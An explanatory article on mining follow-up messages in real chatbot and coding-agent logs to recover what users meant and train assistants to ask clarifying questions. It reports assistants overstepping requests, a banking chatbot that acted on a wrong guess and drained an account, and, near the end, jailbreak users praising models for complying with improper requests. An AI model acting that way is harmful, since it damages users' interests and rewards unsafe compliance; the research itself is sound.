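# Recovering what users meant from the later turns of real chatbot conversations

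## What later messages can show about a vague first request

People often give a chatbot a request of a few words, read the reply, and only then explain what they wanted. Researchers collect these explanations from records of real conversations and use them to train chatbots to find out what a person wants before doing the work, usually by asking.

A *log* is a stored record of a real conversation between a user and a chatbot or coding agent (an assistant that can also edit files and run commands). Each message from the user or the assistant is a *turn*. The user's first message on a task is the *opening request*, and any later message from the user in that conversation is a *follow-up*. The *hidden intent* is what the user wanted when writing the opening request but did not say in it. Something the user started wanting only after that, often from reading the reply, is a *change of mind*.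 An assistant could not have discovered it at the start, even by asking good questions.

A follow-up may carry *implicit feedback*, meaning that it shows, without any rating, whether the last reply was what the user wanted. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, give the example "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which shows that the plot fell short. *Pushback* is the narrower case in which the user corrects or rejects the assistant's work, or reports that it failed. Many follow-ups are neither. For one analysis in *WildReward* (2026), a language model sorted 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, into positive, negative and neutral. About 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous reply, so they give no evidence of what the user had wanted from it.

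### A letter to a landlord

Follow-ups can relate to an opening request in different ways, as this invented conversation shows. A user writes, "Write a letter to my landlord about the heating", and the assistant drafts a stern complaint without asking any questions. The user then sends four follow-ups, and the assistant redrafts the letter after each: (A) "Softer, I'm behind on rent and don't want to annoy him"; (B) "Half as long"; (C) "Now in Polish"; and (D) "Actually, ask for a rent reduction too".

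Follow-up A seems to reveal a hidden intent. The user was presumably behind on rent before opening the chat, so the reason for wanting a softer tone predates the draft. Follow-up D looks like a change of mind. "Actually" and "too" both mark an addition, and the new demand fits poorly with the wish not to annoy the landlord, perhaps because the milder draft made the user bolder.

B and C are unclear. The user may have wanted a short letter from the beginning, or may have formed a view about length only after seeing a long one. C could mean that the landlord reads Polish, which the user would have known all along, or that a Polish-speaking flatmate has just asked for a copy. The user may also have always planned a Polish letter and wanted to check the English first. A late request is weak evidence that the user only recently started wanting something, because real users tend to hand over a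 task in pieces. In the human conversations used as the benchmark in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), users take about 34 words to reveal each part of a task and put less of it into the early messages than most simulated users do.

Asking good questions includes choosing what to ask about. The question "How do you get on with your landlord, and should the letter be firm or friendly?" would probably have drawn out A. An equally sensible question about what exactly is wrong with the heating would have produced a better-informed letter in the wrong tone.

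To teach that skill, researchers turn conversations like this one into training episodes. A *training episode* consists of an opening request, a hidden intent and a way to score the model. Here the request would be the user's first sentence, the hidden intent would be a gentle letter because the tenant is behind on rent, and the score might depend on whether the final letter is gentle. The model sees only the request. The real user is no longer there to answer questions, so researchers use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user and answers from the hidden intent. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses episodes of this form for image generation. The assistant prepares to generate an image from a request with some details missing. Its instructions are to ask one short question about the unclear detail that would matter most to the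 user, and its score reflects how much of the hidden detail it recovers.

### Why anyone mines logs

People often have good reason to leave things out of their requests. Ambiguity makes language economical, because a speaker can skip whatever the listener can infer. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) points out that users may also be unable to put all their preferences into words, or reasonably unwilling to take the trouble. It also reports that more than 23% of 600 requests from OpenAssistant, an open collection of conversations, were severely under-specified.

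An assistant that guesses wrong about a missing detail in a letter wastes a minute of the user's time, but a wrong guess does more harm if the assistant can act on it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to pay by credit card at the end of the month. Instead, it pays immediately with all the money in the customer's checking account, leaving the customer with overdraft fees and nothing to cover them. If the chatbot had checked its understanding first, the customer could have explained their plan, including facts the chatbot couldn't have known, such as a change in the due date.

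Assistants seldom ask clarifying questions. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled turns from WildChat and from logs of Microsoft's Bing Chat, using a language model whose labels they had compared with their own. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. Users sought or offered clarification in 6% of theirs, directly corrected a misunderstanding in 18%, and restated an earlier request in another 5%. In 45% of their turns, the chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which may be the most common reason for messages like "Half as long".

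Shaikh and colleagues also examined conversations in which a human played the assistant. These human assistants asked for clarification in 2% of turns, the same rate as the chatbots, but their users had to correct a misunderstanding in only 3% of turns. The tasks differed between the collections, so the researchers warn against comparing the figures too directly. Still, rarely asking for clarification is a problem only when users often have to correct the assistant, as they did with the chatbots.

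Models rarely ask what a vague request means, even when they can recognise that it is vague. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on which of several films the person means. When asked outright whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions without that prompt, the models typically answered directly more than 95% of the time, and even those readiest to ask did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The recognition rates overstate how well the models can spot ambiguity, since most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. The models are also old by now (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest), but the reluctance to ask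 has continued, at least in programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in logs running to September 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts.

Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask when a task is ambiguous, and its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives evidence that this has some effect. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of turns that Claude Code ended itself, 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic adds that Claude Code may still be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and usage data of this sort cannot show whether it is.

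Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, conjecture that assistants may guess because of how developers collect the ratings used in training. A rater usually reads a conversation so far and ranks several candidates for the assistant's next reply, without seeing what would have happened afterwards. Suppose the candidates are a finished letter to the landlord and a one-line question about tone. The letter looks helpful because it is complete, and the rater, who is not in the user's position, has no reason to find it too stern. The question looks less helpful because it leaves the letter unwritten. Over many such comparisons, raters would favour a confident guess, and training would pass that preference on to the assistant. Zhang and colleagues call this explanation speculation, and they propose judging a question by the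 answer it eventually leads to. Su and Cardie also suspect the rewards used in training. Neither team tested the explanation on the commercial assistants whose behaviour prompted it, so it remains plausible but unproven.

Logs avoid the rater's blind spot because they record the reaction of the person who wanted the letter. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half contained feedback on the assistant's work, most of it negative. Users give this feedback unprompted while getting something done, so nobody has to interrupt them to ask for a rating.

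The main alternative is to collect ambiguous requests and have annotators write out each possible meaning. This works for short factual questions. Su and Cardie's sample paired 575 ambiguous questions with 2,460 more specific versions, about four per question, each with its own answer. Nobody could list every possible meaning of a request for a letter to a landlord. Shaikh and colleagues make the same point about cover letters and creative writing, where no correct answer exists in advance and the participants have to work out their goal as they go.

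### The question nobody asked

The main difficulty with this method is that a log contains the model's guess and the user's correction, but almost never the question the model could have asked instead. Liu and colleagues write a conversation as a sequence u₁, m₁, u₂, m₂ and so on, where u is a user's message and m is the model's reply. The landlord log contains u₁ (the request), m₁ (the stern draft) and u₂ (follow-up A). A training episode needs a question in place of m₁, followed by the user's answer. Neither was ever written, so researchers have to infer both from u₂, which the user wrote in response to the draft.

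The inference can go wrong because a correction depends on the guess it corrects. The user sent follow-up A because the draft was stern. If the assistant had written a friendly letter, the user might have sent it without mentioning the rent, and the log would not show that intent even though the user still had it. The log therefore shows the user's wishes only where the reply went against them. Elsewhere, the user's silence could mean satisfaction, indifference or a decision to fix the letter by hand.

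The answer to a question might also differ from the correction. A user who is asked "firm or friendly?" may reply "friendly" and keep the arrears private. Another may have no opinion about tone until they see a harsh draft. If asked beforehand, that user would have said they didn't mind, and the want in A, although it rests on an older fact, would not yet have existed.

A user's request gives a little information about whether a correction is coming. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict what kind of message a user would send next from the user's current message alone, without the assistant's reply. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.61, against 0.51 for a general-purpose model given a few examples. The shortfall may come from the influence of the reply, differences between users, errors in the labels, or a weak forecaster, and the score alone does not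 show which. Shaikh and colleagues argue that a few requests, such as "write me a resume", are so bare that the user will have to go back and forth whatever the assistant replies. For those requests, the assistant's failure to ask a clarifying question matters more than which guess it makes.

Ordinary logs also lack the user's reasons unless the user states them. The landlord user gave one in follow-up A, but "Half as long" comes with none. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) is a dataset that includes such reasons. Its participants talked to one of 20 models about everyday tasks and attached notes giving a reason for a message they had sent or a reaction to a reply they had received. Notes like these could settle some cases such as B and C, but they come from people who knew they were in a study, and the large public logs have nothing comparable.

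Researchers first choose logs, then find the follow-ups that correct or restate a request and judge whether each one reveals a hidden intent or a change of mind. Next, they write training episodes from the cases they trust, build a simulated user to answer questions the real user was never asked, and train the assistant on the result. At every step, they also have to protect the people whose conversations they use.

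## Which users and conversations a log contains and which it misses

Most records of chatbot conversations belong to the companies that run the chatbots, and outsiders cannot read them. Microsoft researchers, for example, studied 13.5 million conversations with the coding agent GitHub Copilot but published only summary figures, as Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentLogs*. Work on hidden intents therefore depends on a handful of public logs. Each collects conversations differently and so has its own *selection bias*, the error caused by systematic differences between the conversations it includes and those it leaves out.

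WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain conversations with general chatbots. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) uses WildChat because it records what people ask for in ordinary use. Logs of programmers working with coding agents are newer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines early sessions from SWE-chat with chat histories that programmers exported with a tool called SpecStory. AgentLogs, the largest of the coding logs, covers agents that run on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code in *repositories*, which each hold one project's code and its history.

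| Log | Size | How a conversation gets in | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1,039,785 conversations, April 2023 to May 2024 | People use ChatGPT for free and let the researchers publish the conversations | Potts and Sudhof |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | About a million conversations | People compare models on a website, Chatbot Arena | Liu and colleagues |
| SWE-chat | Nearly 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, to September 2026 | Programmers install a recording tool, Entire.io, and publish the sessions with their code | Baumann and colleagues |
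| SpecStory exports | 14,789 sessions from 1,441 repositories, September 2024 to April 2026 | Researchers search GitHub for exported chat histories in public repositories | Tang and colleagues |
| AgentLogs | 363,624 tasks from 40,565 repositories, May 2025 to September 2026 | GitHub displays the sessions of its cloud agents on public repositories, and researchers copy them | Richards and colleagues |

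### Who gets recorded

WildChat is a better source than Chatbot Arena for recovering hidden intents. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question and rank the answers of two unnamed models. Liu and colleagues point out that these people came to evaluate models, whereas WildChat's users were doing daily tasks. The LMSYS conversations are also shorter, with more ill-defined tasks and edge cases. Someone who types "Write a letter to my landlord about the heating" to see which model writes better may not have a landlord. If that person then asks for a softer letter, they may only be checking whether the model can soften one, and a reader with only the text could not tell them apart from a tenant who is behind on rent.

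WildChat, which was collected by offering free access to ChatGPT, contains large groups of unusual, repetitive conversations. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sampled about 27,000 English conversations from WildChat-4.8M, an enlarged version that runs to August 2025. About 16% of the sample were variations on one recipe for writing image prompts that had gone viral in 2023. Another 6% opened by telling the model that it was an AI named Zexy, chatting in a group for the online game Blockman Go. Potts and Sudhof guess that somebody was running a bot on the free service, and they estimate that the full collection contains over 200,000 of these Zexy transcripts.

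The later messages in the Blockman transcripts seem to come from different people. A researcher who read the second message as the first writer's reaction would attribute one player's wants to another. All the Blockman transcripts in the sample date from April to July 2025, so a researcher who kept only the most recent conversations to study newer models would have a much higher proportion of them. Potts and Sudhof left both groups out of their main analyses, which removed 22% of the sample.

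SWE-chat draws on a narrower group. Its programmers chose to install a recorder that launched publicly only in February 2026, and Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters who may work differently from other programmers, particularly those working on private company code. About 16% of the sessions come from one repository, which belongs to Entire.io, the company that makes the recorder. Unless researchers cap that repository's share, a model trained on corrections from SWE-chat will learn a good deal about what Entire.io's programmers tend to want.

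The mix of users and conversations in a log also changes quickly. Between SWE-chat's April and September 2026 releases, the number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions run on Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. The share of agent-written code that programmers kept in their saved work rose from 44% to 59%. Better agents and a different group of programmers may each explain some of that rise, but these totals do not separate the two effects.

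The SpecStory exports go further back but include less information about the assistant. They omit the agent's name in 9,114 of the 14,789 sessions and the underlying model in all of them. A correction from late 2024 may therefore reflect the weakness of a model no longer in use, and may be poor evidence of what a current assistant should have asked.

AgentLogs doesn't depend on users opting in. Richards and colleagues collected agent sessions, whether or not the agent succeeded, from public repositories that at least ten GitHub users had starred (bookmarked). The log's coverage is still narrow, because about 2% of those repositories had any agent tasks, nearly all the sessions used GitHub's own Copilot agent, and sessions on programmers' own machines or in private repositories are absent.

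It is also harder to tell who the user is in AgentLogs. A task in this log is roughly a conversation, and a session is one turn of work by the agent. About 18% of sessions begin when a programmer assigns the agent an *issue*, a written description of a bug or a wanted feature. One person may have written the issue for human colleagues, and another may have assigned it to the agent and corrected the result. The correction then shows what the second person wanted, which may differ from what the first person meant but didn't write. About 2% of sessions are started by a failed automatic check rather than a human request.

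Other recent logs are less useful. TraceLab covers 4,265 conversations by 43 developers, but its makers removed the prompts before release, so users' intents can't be recovered from it. Potts and Sudhof mention ShareChat, a collection of chatbot conversations up to October 2025, as a possible supplement to WildChat.

### Opening requests that no user wrote

Even in a log of real users, some of the user's turns come from software. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) encountered this while building *RealSWE*, a test of coding agents on realistic requests. They took the first request from each of the 5,851 sessions in an early snapshot of SWE-chat and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging. After reading these, they had to discard 871, or 55%.

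A language model wrote 542 of the discarded requests. Nearly all were plans that Claude Code drafted in its planning mode and the log stored in place of the user's message. Another 273 contained text inserted by a tool, most often a program called Conductor. The last 56 were templates of uncertain origin, or requests that gave only a link or a command without stating the task. That left 718 requests in the users' own words.

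About 64% of these 718 stated only the problem, and just 5% or so of the bug reports mentioned what the program should have done instead. Had the machine-written plans stayed in, users would probably have looked much clearer than they are, because a plan spells out what to build. A researcher who mistook a plan for the user's opening request could easily conclude that there was no hidden intent to find.

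Discarding sessions that begin with a plan introduces its own bias. Such a session probably continues an earlier exchange in which the programmer described the task in their own words, so the filter loses programmers who may be more careful than most. It would be better to use the earlier exchange where it survives. Kim and colleagues also had no reason to keep requests to explain existing code, since they were testing whether agents could fix and extend programs. Baumann and colleagues found that such requests were the most common specific kind in SWE-chat, at 18% of prompts, so anyone who reuses the 718 to study vague requests in general should add them back.

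### Starting again in a new window

A person who gets a bad answer may abandon the conversation and start another. The tenant who got a stern letter, for example, could open a new chat and write, "Write a friendly letter to my landlord about the heating, I'm behind on rent." A researcher who can link the two conversations can see clearly what the first request left out. Without the link, the conversations appear to come from two users, one who had no complaints and one who writes unusually good requests.

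WildChat's users were anonymous, and the Blockman transcripts show that even a single conversation can involve more than one person. Sessions in the coding logs can be linked by repository. The SpecStory files also carry dates, so Tang and colleagues could compare neighbouring sessions in the same repository. They found that breakdowns between programmer and agent tended to persist from one session to the next. But several programmers can share a repository, so these links connect a project's sessions, not necessarily one person's. AgentLogs keeps each user's GitHub name and number, which makes links between a person's sessions much more reliable but also makes that person easier to identify.

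### Users who say nothing

Researchers who look for pushback keep the conversations in which a user objected. To find out how many failures this leaves out, Potts and Sudhof drew 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, after excluding adversarial and explicit ones and those in which the assistant refused immediately. Three language models tagged each conversation for 63 signs of how it was going, such as user frustration or the assistant acknowledging a correction. One of the models then used only the tags to decide whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had shown it.

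That process marked 62,557 conversations as failures. The failure was visible in 12% of them, mixed in 9%, and invisible in the other 79%, where the user gave no overt sign that something had gone wrong. The kind of invisible failure closest to a missed hidden intent is what Potts and Sudhof call the silent mismatch, where the assistant pursues a goal other than the user's and the reply is plausible enough that neither side remarks on it. They describe it as extremely common.

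The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two models working from the same tags agreed on 94% of conversations, so they apply the categories consistently, but they may not apply them correctly. The most common failure was the "walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained end to the conversation, which would look much the same if the user had got what they needed and left.

The share of invisible failures also depends heavily on conversations with a single user message, which make up 63% of the sample. Users can't correct a reply without writing again, and the share falls from 79% overall to 50% in longer conversations. Potts and Sudhof say that single-message conversations do not account for most of the invisible failures, but their own percentages imply that they do. For the overall share to be 79%, at least 58% of all failures must have happened in single-message conversations, which would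 then contain nearly three-quarters of the invisible ones. For mining later turns, the 50% figure is more useful, because researchers need a second user message anyway. Even in those conversations, a search for objections would miss about half the failures.

Potts and Sudhof had several newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, generate new answers to 2,000 of the single-message requests. Failures fell substantially. The great majority of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user was there to react to the new answers.

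A user's later message may also be about something else. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, looked for the outcomes of conversations in which people wanted help buying something. Of 317 conversations, 67 qualified after a duplicate was removed, and most were about hotels, travel and leisure. In 49 of the 67, the user never wrote again about the same purchase. The user sent some later message in 23 conversations, but in five of them it concerned another task. Counting all 23 as reactions to the advice would overstate the true number, 18, by more than a quarter.

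The 18 remaining conversations contained 47 follow-ups, which asked for more options, prices or cancellation terms. One user turned down the suggested accommodation because of cost and distance. Nobody reported buying anything or giving up on the purchase. A user who stopped writing after getting a list of hotels could have booked one, searched another website or cancelled the trip, and the log would look the same in each case. The study is small, and its conversations came from Aiso, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers and had selected them for their business interest. A single AI assistant labelled the conversations, and no human independently checked the labels. The proportions may well differ elsewhere, though it is plausible that people leave the chat to look at the hotels once they have a list.

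SWE-chat misses some of the worst failures. Entire.io saves a session along with the code that the programmer commits, so a session is not saved if the programmer throws away everything the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues estimated how much these missing sessions could lower the average success score. A language model had rated the success of each recorded session from 0 to 100, and the mean was 73.2. If programmers had abandoned 10% of all sessions, and each of those deserved a score of zero, the mean over all sessions would be 65.9. It would be 58.6 with 20% abandoned and 51.2 with 30%.

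Nobody knows the real share, and zero is probably too low a score for a session that may have taught the programmer something, so the calculation gives only a sense of scale, not a corrected mean. The gap is a bigger problem for mining than for the average, because programmers probably throw away everything when the agent has badly misunderstood them, and a good question at the start would have prevented those misunderstandings. AgentLogs includes such sessions because it takes in every session that GitHub displays.

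A log may also record a user's objection but not how it was resolved. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in the SpecStory exports and SWE-chat in which a programmer's messages showed that the agent had gone wrong, and only 9% had a resolution in the log. They excluded cases in which a programmer silently rejected the work or rewrote the code by hand. Without a recorded resolution, a researcher cannot check whether the assistant's next attempt, made after seeing the correction, was what the programmer had wanted.

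Users also differ in how readily they object. In the fluency study, Potts and Sudhof had a language model grade each user's skill with AI from the conversation. Failures occurred in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. Of the most skilled users' failures, 59% were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled. The most skilled users also attempted harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale against 1.5, which may explain some of their extra failures.

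The difference in visibility comes partly from the method. The grader treated refining and questioning the assistant's answers as signs of skill, so users who objected raised their grade by objecting. A measure of skill from outside the conversation, such as a questionnaire, would probably show a smaller gap. The gap probably wouldn't vanish, since a user needs some idea of what a good answer looks like to notice a poor one. SWE-chat also seems to lean towards skilled users who object. The most common type of user that Baumann and colleagues identified was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and corrects the details.

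### An invented log of 1,000 requests

This example uses invented numbers to show how these gaps affect a training set. Suppose a log contains 1,000 vague requests, and the assistant guesses the missing detail each time. It guesses wrong in 400 cases, and users object in 100 of them. A program that searches for objections finds all 100. It also wrongly flags 30 conversations in which the guess was right, perhaps because the user's next request sounded like a complaint.

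The researcher now has 130 flagged conversations and concludes that the assistant should have asked a question in 13% of cases. The true figure is 40%, and the estimate is too low because 300 users said nothing. A more accurate search program would not bring the estimate closer, since removing the 30 mistakes would lower it to 10%.

Those users cause a bigger problem if the researcher labels the other 870 conversations "satisfied", because more than a third of them are failures. The labels would then mark 300 wrong guesses as good behaviour and only 100 as bad, so training a model on them would mostly encourage the guessing that the researcher set out to stop.

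Suppose experts and novices each receive 200 wrong guesses. If experts object to half of theirs and novices to a tenth, the log will contain 100 objections from experts and 20 from novices. Experts then supply 83% of the corrections, though they received only half the wrong guesses. If experts tend to want brief technical answers and novices want the terms explained, a preference for brevity will appear about five times as often as a preference for explanation among the hidden intents recovered from this log. The assistant will then learn to ask questions or make assumptions that suit experts better than novices.

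### What researchers can do about silence

The simplest remedy is to leave the silent conversations unlabelled. In the example, the researcher would train on the 130 flagged cases, of which 77% are genuine, and would no longer train the model to treat 300 wrong guesses as right. But the model would then see hardly any requests for which guessing was fine. It might learn to ask a question every time, which would annoy the 600 users whose requests it had guessed correctly. Some conversations give evidence of a good guess, for instance when a user thanks the assistant and builds on its answer, but users who say thank you may be as unusual as those who complain. Leaving cases unlabelled also does not correct the excess of experts.

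Weighting adjusts for the overrepresentation of experts. The researcher weights each correction by the inverse of the probability that such a user would have made it. An expert's correction counts twice because experts object half the time, and a novice's counts ten times because novices object a tenth of the time. The 100 expert corrections then represent 200 failures, as do the 20 novice corrections, which restores the balance between the two groups.

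A log alone doesn't show how likely users are to object to a failure. That likelihood is the number of objections divided by the number of failures, and the log records objections, but most failures are invisible. Twenty corrections from novices could mean 200 failures with a tenth corrected or 400 with a twentieth corrected. One could use the shares of visible failures from Potts and Sudhof, 59% and 12%, but those depend on a grader that treated objecting as a sign of skill.

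Even if the estimated chances of speaking up are right, weighting assumes that the novices who spoke up wanted the same things as those who kept quiet. If the novices who object are unusually confident, a weight of ten counts these unrepresentative users ten times. It also turns one falsely flagged novice conversation into ten failures. And no weight can recover a kind of conversation that never enters the log, such as the sessions that SWE-chat's programmers threw away.

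A random audit can estimate how likely users are to object to a wrong guess, which weighting requires. For example, people could judge whether the assistant guessed right in 100 of the 870 silent conversations, chosen at random. On average they would find 34 or 35 failures, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Combined with a check of the flagged cases, this puts the true rate of wrong guesses between roughly 32% and 48%, a better estimate than 13%. Auditing experts and novices separately would give each group's chance of objecting.

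An audit can find only the failures its reviewers recognise, and a missed hidden intent is about the hardest kind to recognise. A reviewer can spot a wrong date or a program that crashes but, like the raters whose rankings train assistants, has no reason to think a landlord letter is too stern. If reviewers noticed only a third of the silent failures in the example, a full audit would put the failure rate at 20%, half the true rate. The models that labelled WildChat for Potts and Sudhof had the same limitation.

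Only the user can say whether the letter was too stern, so the remaining option is to ask. A chatbot's operator could ask a random sample of users a short exit question, such as "Did you get what you wanted, and if not, what was missing?" This cannot add missing information to existing logs, and it brings back some of the interruption that implicit feedback avoids. It would also not identify people who unknowingly accept a wrong answer.

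Users can also ignore the question, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. In the example, the survey would give a failure rate of 57% if dissatisfied users were twice as likely to reply as satisfied ones, and 25% if they were half as likely. The operator could narrow this range by offering a random subset of users a small payment to answer and checking whether the failure rate changes as more of them reply. For coding agents, the most useful time to ask would be when a programmer discards the agent's work, since that is when SWE-chat loses the session.

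## Finding the messages that correct or restate a request

Researchers have to search a log for follow-ups that correct or restate an earlier request. A million conversations are too many to read, so a program does most of the searching, and its mistakes carry through to the training episodes. Amazon ran this kind of search on its voice assistant, Alexa, about three years before ChatGPT appeared.

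### Rephrased requests to Alexa

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Alexa might mishear a request for the band Imagine Dragons as "play maj and dragons" and reply that it can't find the artist. Some users then give up, and some ask for pop music instead. Others repeat the band's name more clearly, which supplies the correct version of the request.

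The researchers collected three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and split them into sessions, with at most 45 seconds between consecutive requests. They replaced each request with Alexa's interpretation of it (for example, play music, album "Despicable Me") so that different wordings of the same request would count together. They counted a session as a failure if the user interrupted with something like "stop" or if it ended after Alexa had failed to handle a request, and as a success otherwise.

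From these sessions they built a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each step depends only on the step before. To decide whether to replace a request s with another request t, they calculated

score(t) = P(success | t) × Σₙ Pₙ(t | s)

where Pₙ(t | s) is the probability that a user who starts at s reaches t after n steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 users whose request came out as "maj and dragons" go straight on to "Imagine Dragons", 10 go to "pop music", and 50 give up. "Imagine Dragons" then succeeds 90% of the time and "pop music" 95%, and nobody makes a further request. The scores are 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 for the band and 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 for pop music, so Alexa would silently replace "maj and dragons" with "Imagine Dragons". It would not check with the user, because the researchers saw a confirming question as one more annoyance.

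In live tests the system reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. But the method needs many people to want the same thing, as when thousands ask for the same band. Very few people ask for help writing to a landlord about the heating while behind on rent. The method also assumes a request succeeded if the user says nothing more, so a user who puts up with the wrong song counts as satisfied.

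Learning from corrections also changes the corrections that users make later. Once Alexa rewrites requests, users react to the results of the rewrites, but the next round of training can treat those reactions as responses to the users' original words. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), also from Amazon, reports that this made the system worse over time, both by adding errors and by missing them. Accounting for how each rewrite had performed reduced defects by up to 31%. Chatbots trained on mined corrections would probably have a similar problem. If an assistant learned to write gentle letters, users would ask for softer letters less often and firmer ones more often. A researcher who mined the new log without knowing about the earlier training would wrongly conclude that users prefer firm letters.

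### Five kinds of feedback

People say more varied things to a chatbot than to a music player, so researchers sort follow-ups by type. Liu and colleagues use a scheme that Don-Yehiya and colleagues devised in 2024, with one type of positive feedback and four types of negative. The examples here are invented replies to the stern letter.

| Kind | Example | What it reveals about the user's intent |
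|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Perfect, thanks" | The guess was probably right |
| Rephrasing | "Write a polite letter asking my landlord to fix the heating" | Whatever the new wording adds to the old |
| Complaint without a correction | "That's no good" | Something was wrong, but not what |
| Complaint with a correction | "Softer, I'm behind on rent and don't want to annoy him" | What the user wanted, and sometimes why |
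| Request for missing information | "How long does he have to fix it?" | Something the reply left out, which the user may or may not have wanted at the start |

Complaints that include a correction are the most useful for recovering hidden intents. Rephrasings help only if they add information. In one SWE-chat session that Baumann and colleagues describe, a user asked an agent to update a project's README file, and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. That message reveals no hidden intent because it adds nothing to the original request.

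Follow-up A in the landlord conversation, the request for a softer letter, is a complaint with a correction. B ("Half as long") probably is too, although the user doesn't say anything is wrong. C ("Now in Polish") looks like a new task rather than feedback, unless the landlord reads only Polish and the English draft was a mistake. D ("Actually, ask for a rent reduction too") could be a new task or a request for something missing. Liu and colleagues seem to define negative feedback broadly, since they count a user's request to "continue from 17 step" as negative, so an annotator who followed them might well label D as negative too.

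D was probably a change of mind, yet it could receive the same label as a demand the user had in mind from the beginning. The labels describe how a message relates to the reply before it, not when the user started wanting something.

### How well people and models apply the labels

The 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled came from LMSYS (75) and WildChat (34), and two of the researchers labelled about 54 of them independently. They measured their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

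κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark half of all messages as feedback. If they marked messages at random, they would still agree 50% of the time. If they agree on 85% of messages, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it contained positive, negative or no feedback, and 0.60 when they used all five kinds of feedback plus "no feedback". The lower agreement on the finest labels matters for mining because only those labels separate complaints that say what the user wanted from complaints that don't.

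The researchers then gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to label every follow-up. Of the messages it flagged, 61.1% contained feedback (its *precision*), and it flagged 35.9% of all the feedback messages (its *recall*). An earlier prompt by Don-Yehiya and colleagues had higher precision (76.0%) but lower recall (27.0%).

These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. Liu and colleagues list 271 feedback messages among 327 follow-ups. At that rate, 1,000 feedback messages would come with only about 207 messages without feedback, too few to produce 229 false alarms. Elsewhere they report 443 annotated messages. With that total, there would be about 635 messages without feedback, and the model would have wrongly flagged 36% of them. It also flagged 36% of the messages that did contain feedback, so flagging messages at random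 would have worked just as well.

The accuracy figures are odd too. GPT-4o-mini labeled 41.6% of messages correctly when it only had to separate feedback from no feedback, 55.4% with three labels and 49.0% with six. A correct three-way label implies a correct two-way label, so accuracy should be highest with two labels. Liu and colleagues kept these figures in the version published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The figures could all be correct if the researchers ran the model separately for each set of labels and it happened to do worst on the simplest one. The test is better evidence that GPT-4o-mini did badly on whole conversations than of its exact error rates.

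Newer models probably do better, but the evidence is thin for messages that correct or restate a request. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared GPT-5-mini's feedback labels with their own on 90 conversations. The model's F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80 for messages without feedback and 0.78 for explicit praise. GPT-4o-mini's precision and recall in the earlier study give an F1 of about 0.45 for feedback of any kind, but the two tests used different labels and conversations.

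The 90 conversations contained too few complaints for a reliable score. GPT-5-mini labelled only 15 messages as explicit negative feedback. Sixty of the conversations were with simulated users, who give much more praise than real ones. The test therefore shows that a newer model can recognise praise fairly well, but it doesn't show how well the model can find corrections.

### What people praise

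Praise might seem a good way to find cases where an assistant guessed right. To see what kinds of request led to praise, Liu and colleagues sampled user messages from LMSYS and WildChat. From each dataset, they took 1,000 messages whose replies drew praise, 1,000 whose replies drew complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. They scored the messages with Perspective API, an automatic service that rates text for toxicity.

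In both logs, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read some of them and found that users tended to praise the assistant for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of the praised replies came from *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules, and the users were encouraging the model to continue. Treating all praise as a sign of a good guess would therefore train the assistant partly to comply with harmful requests.

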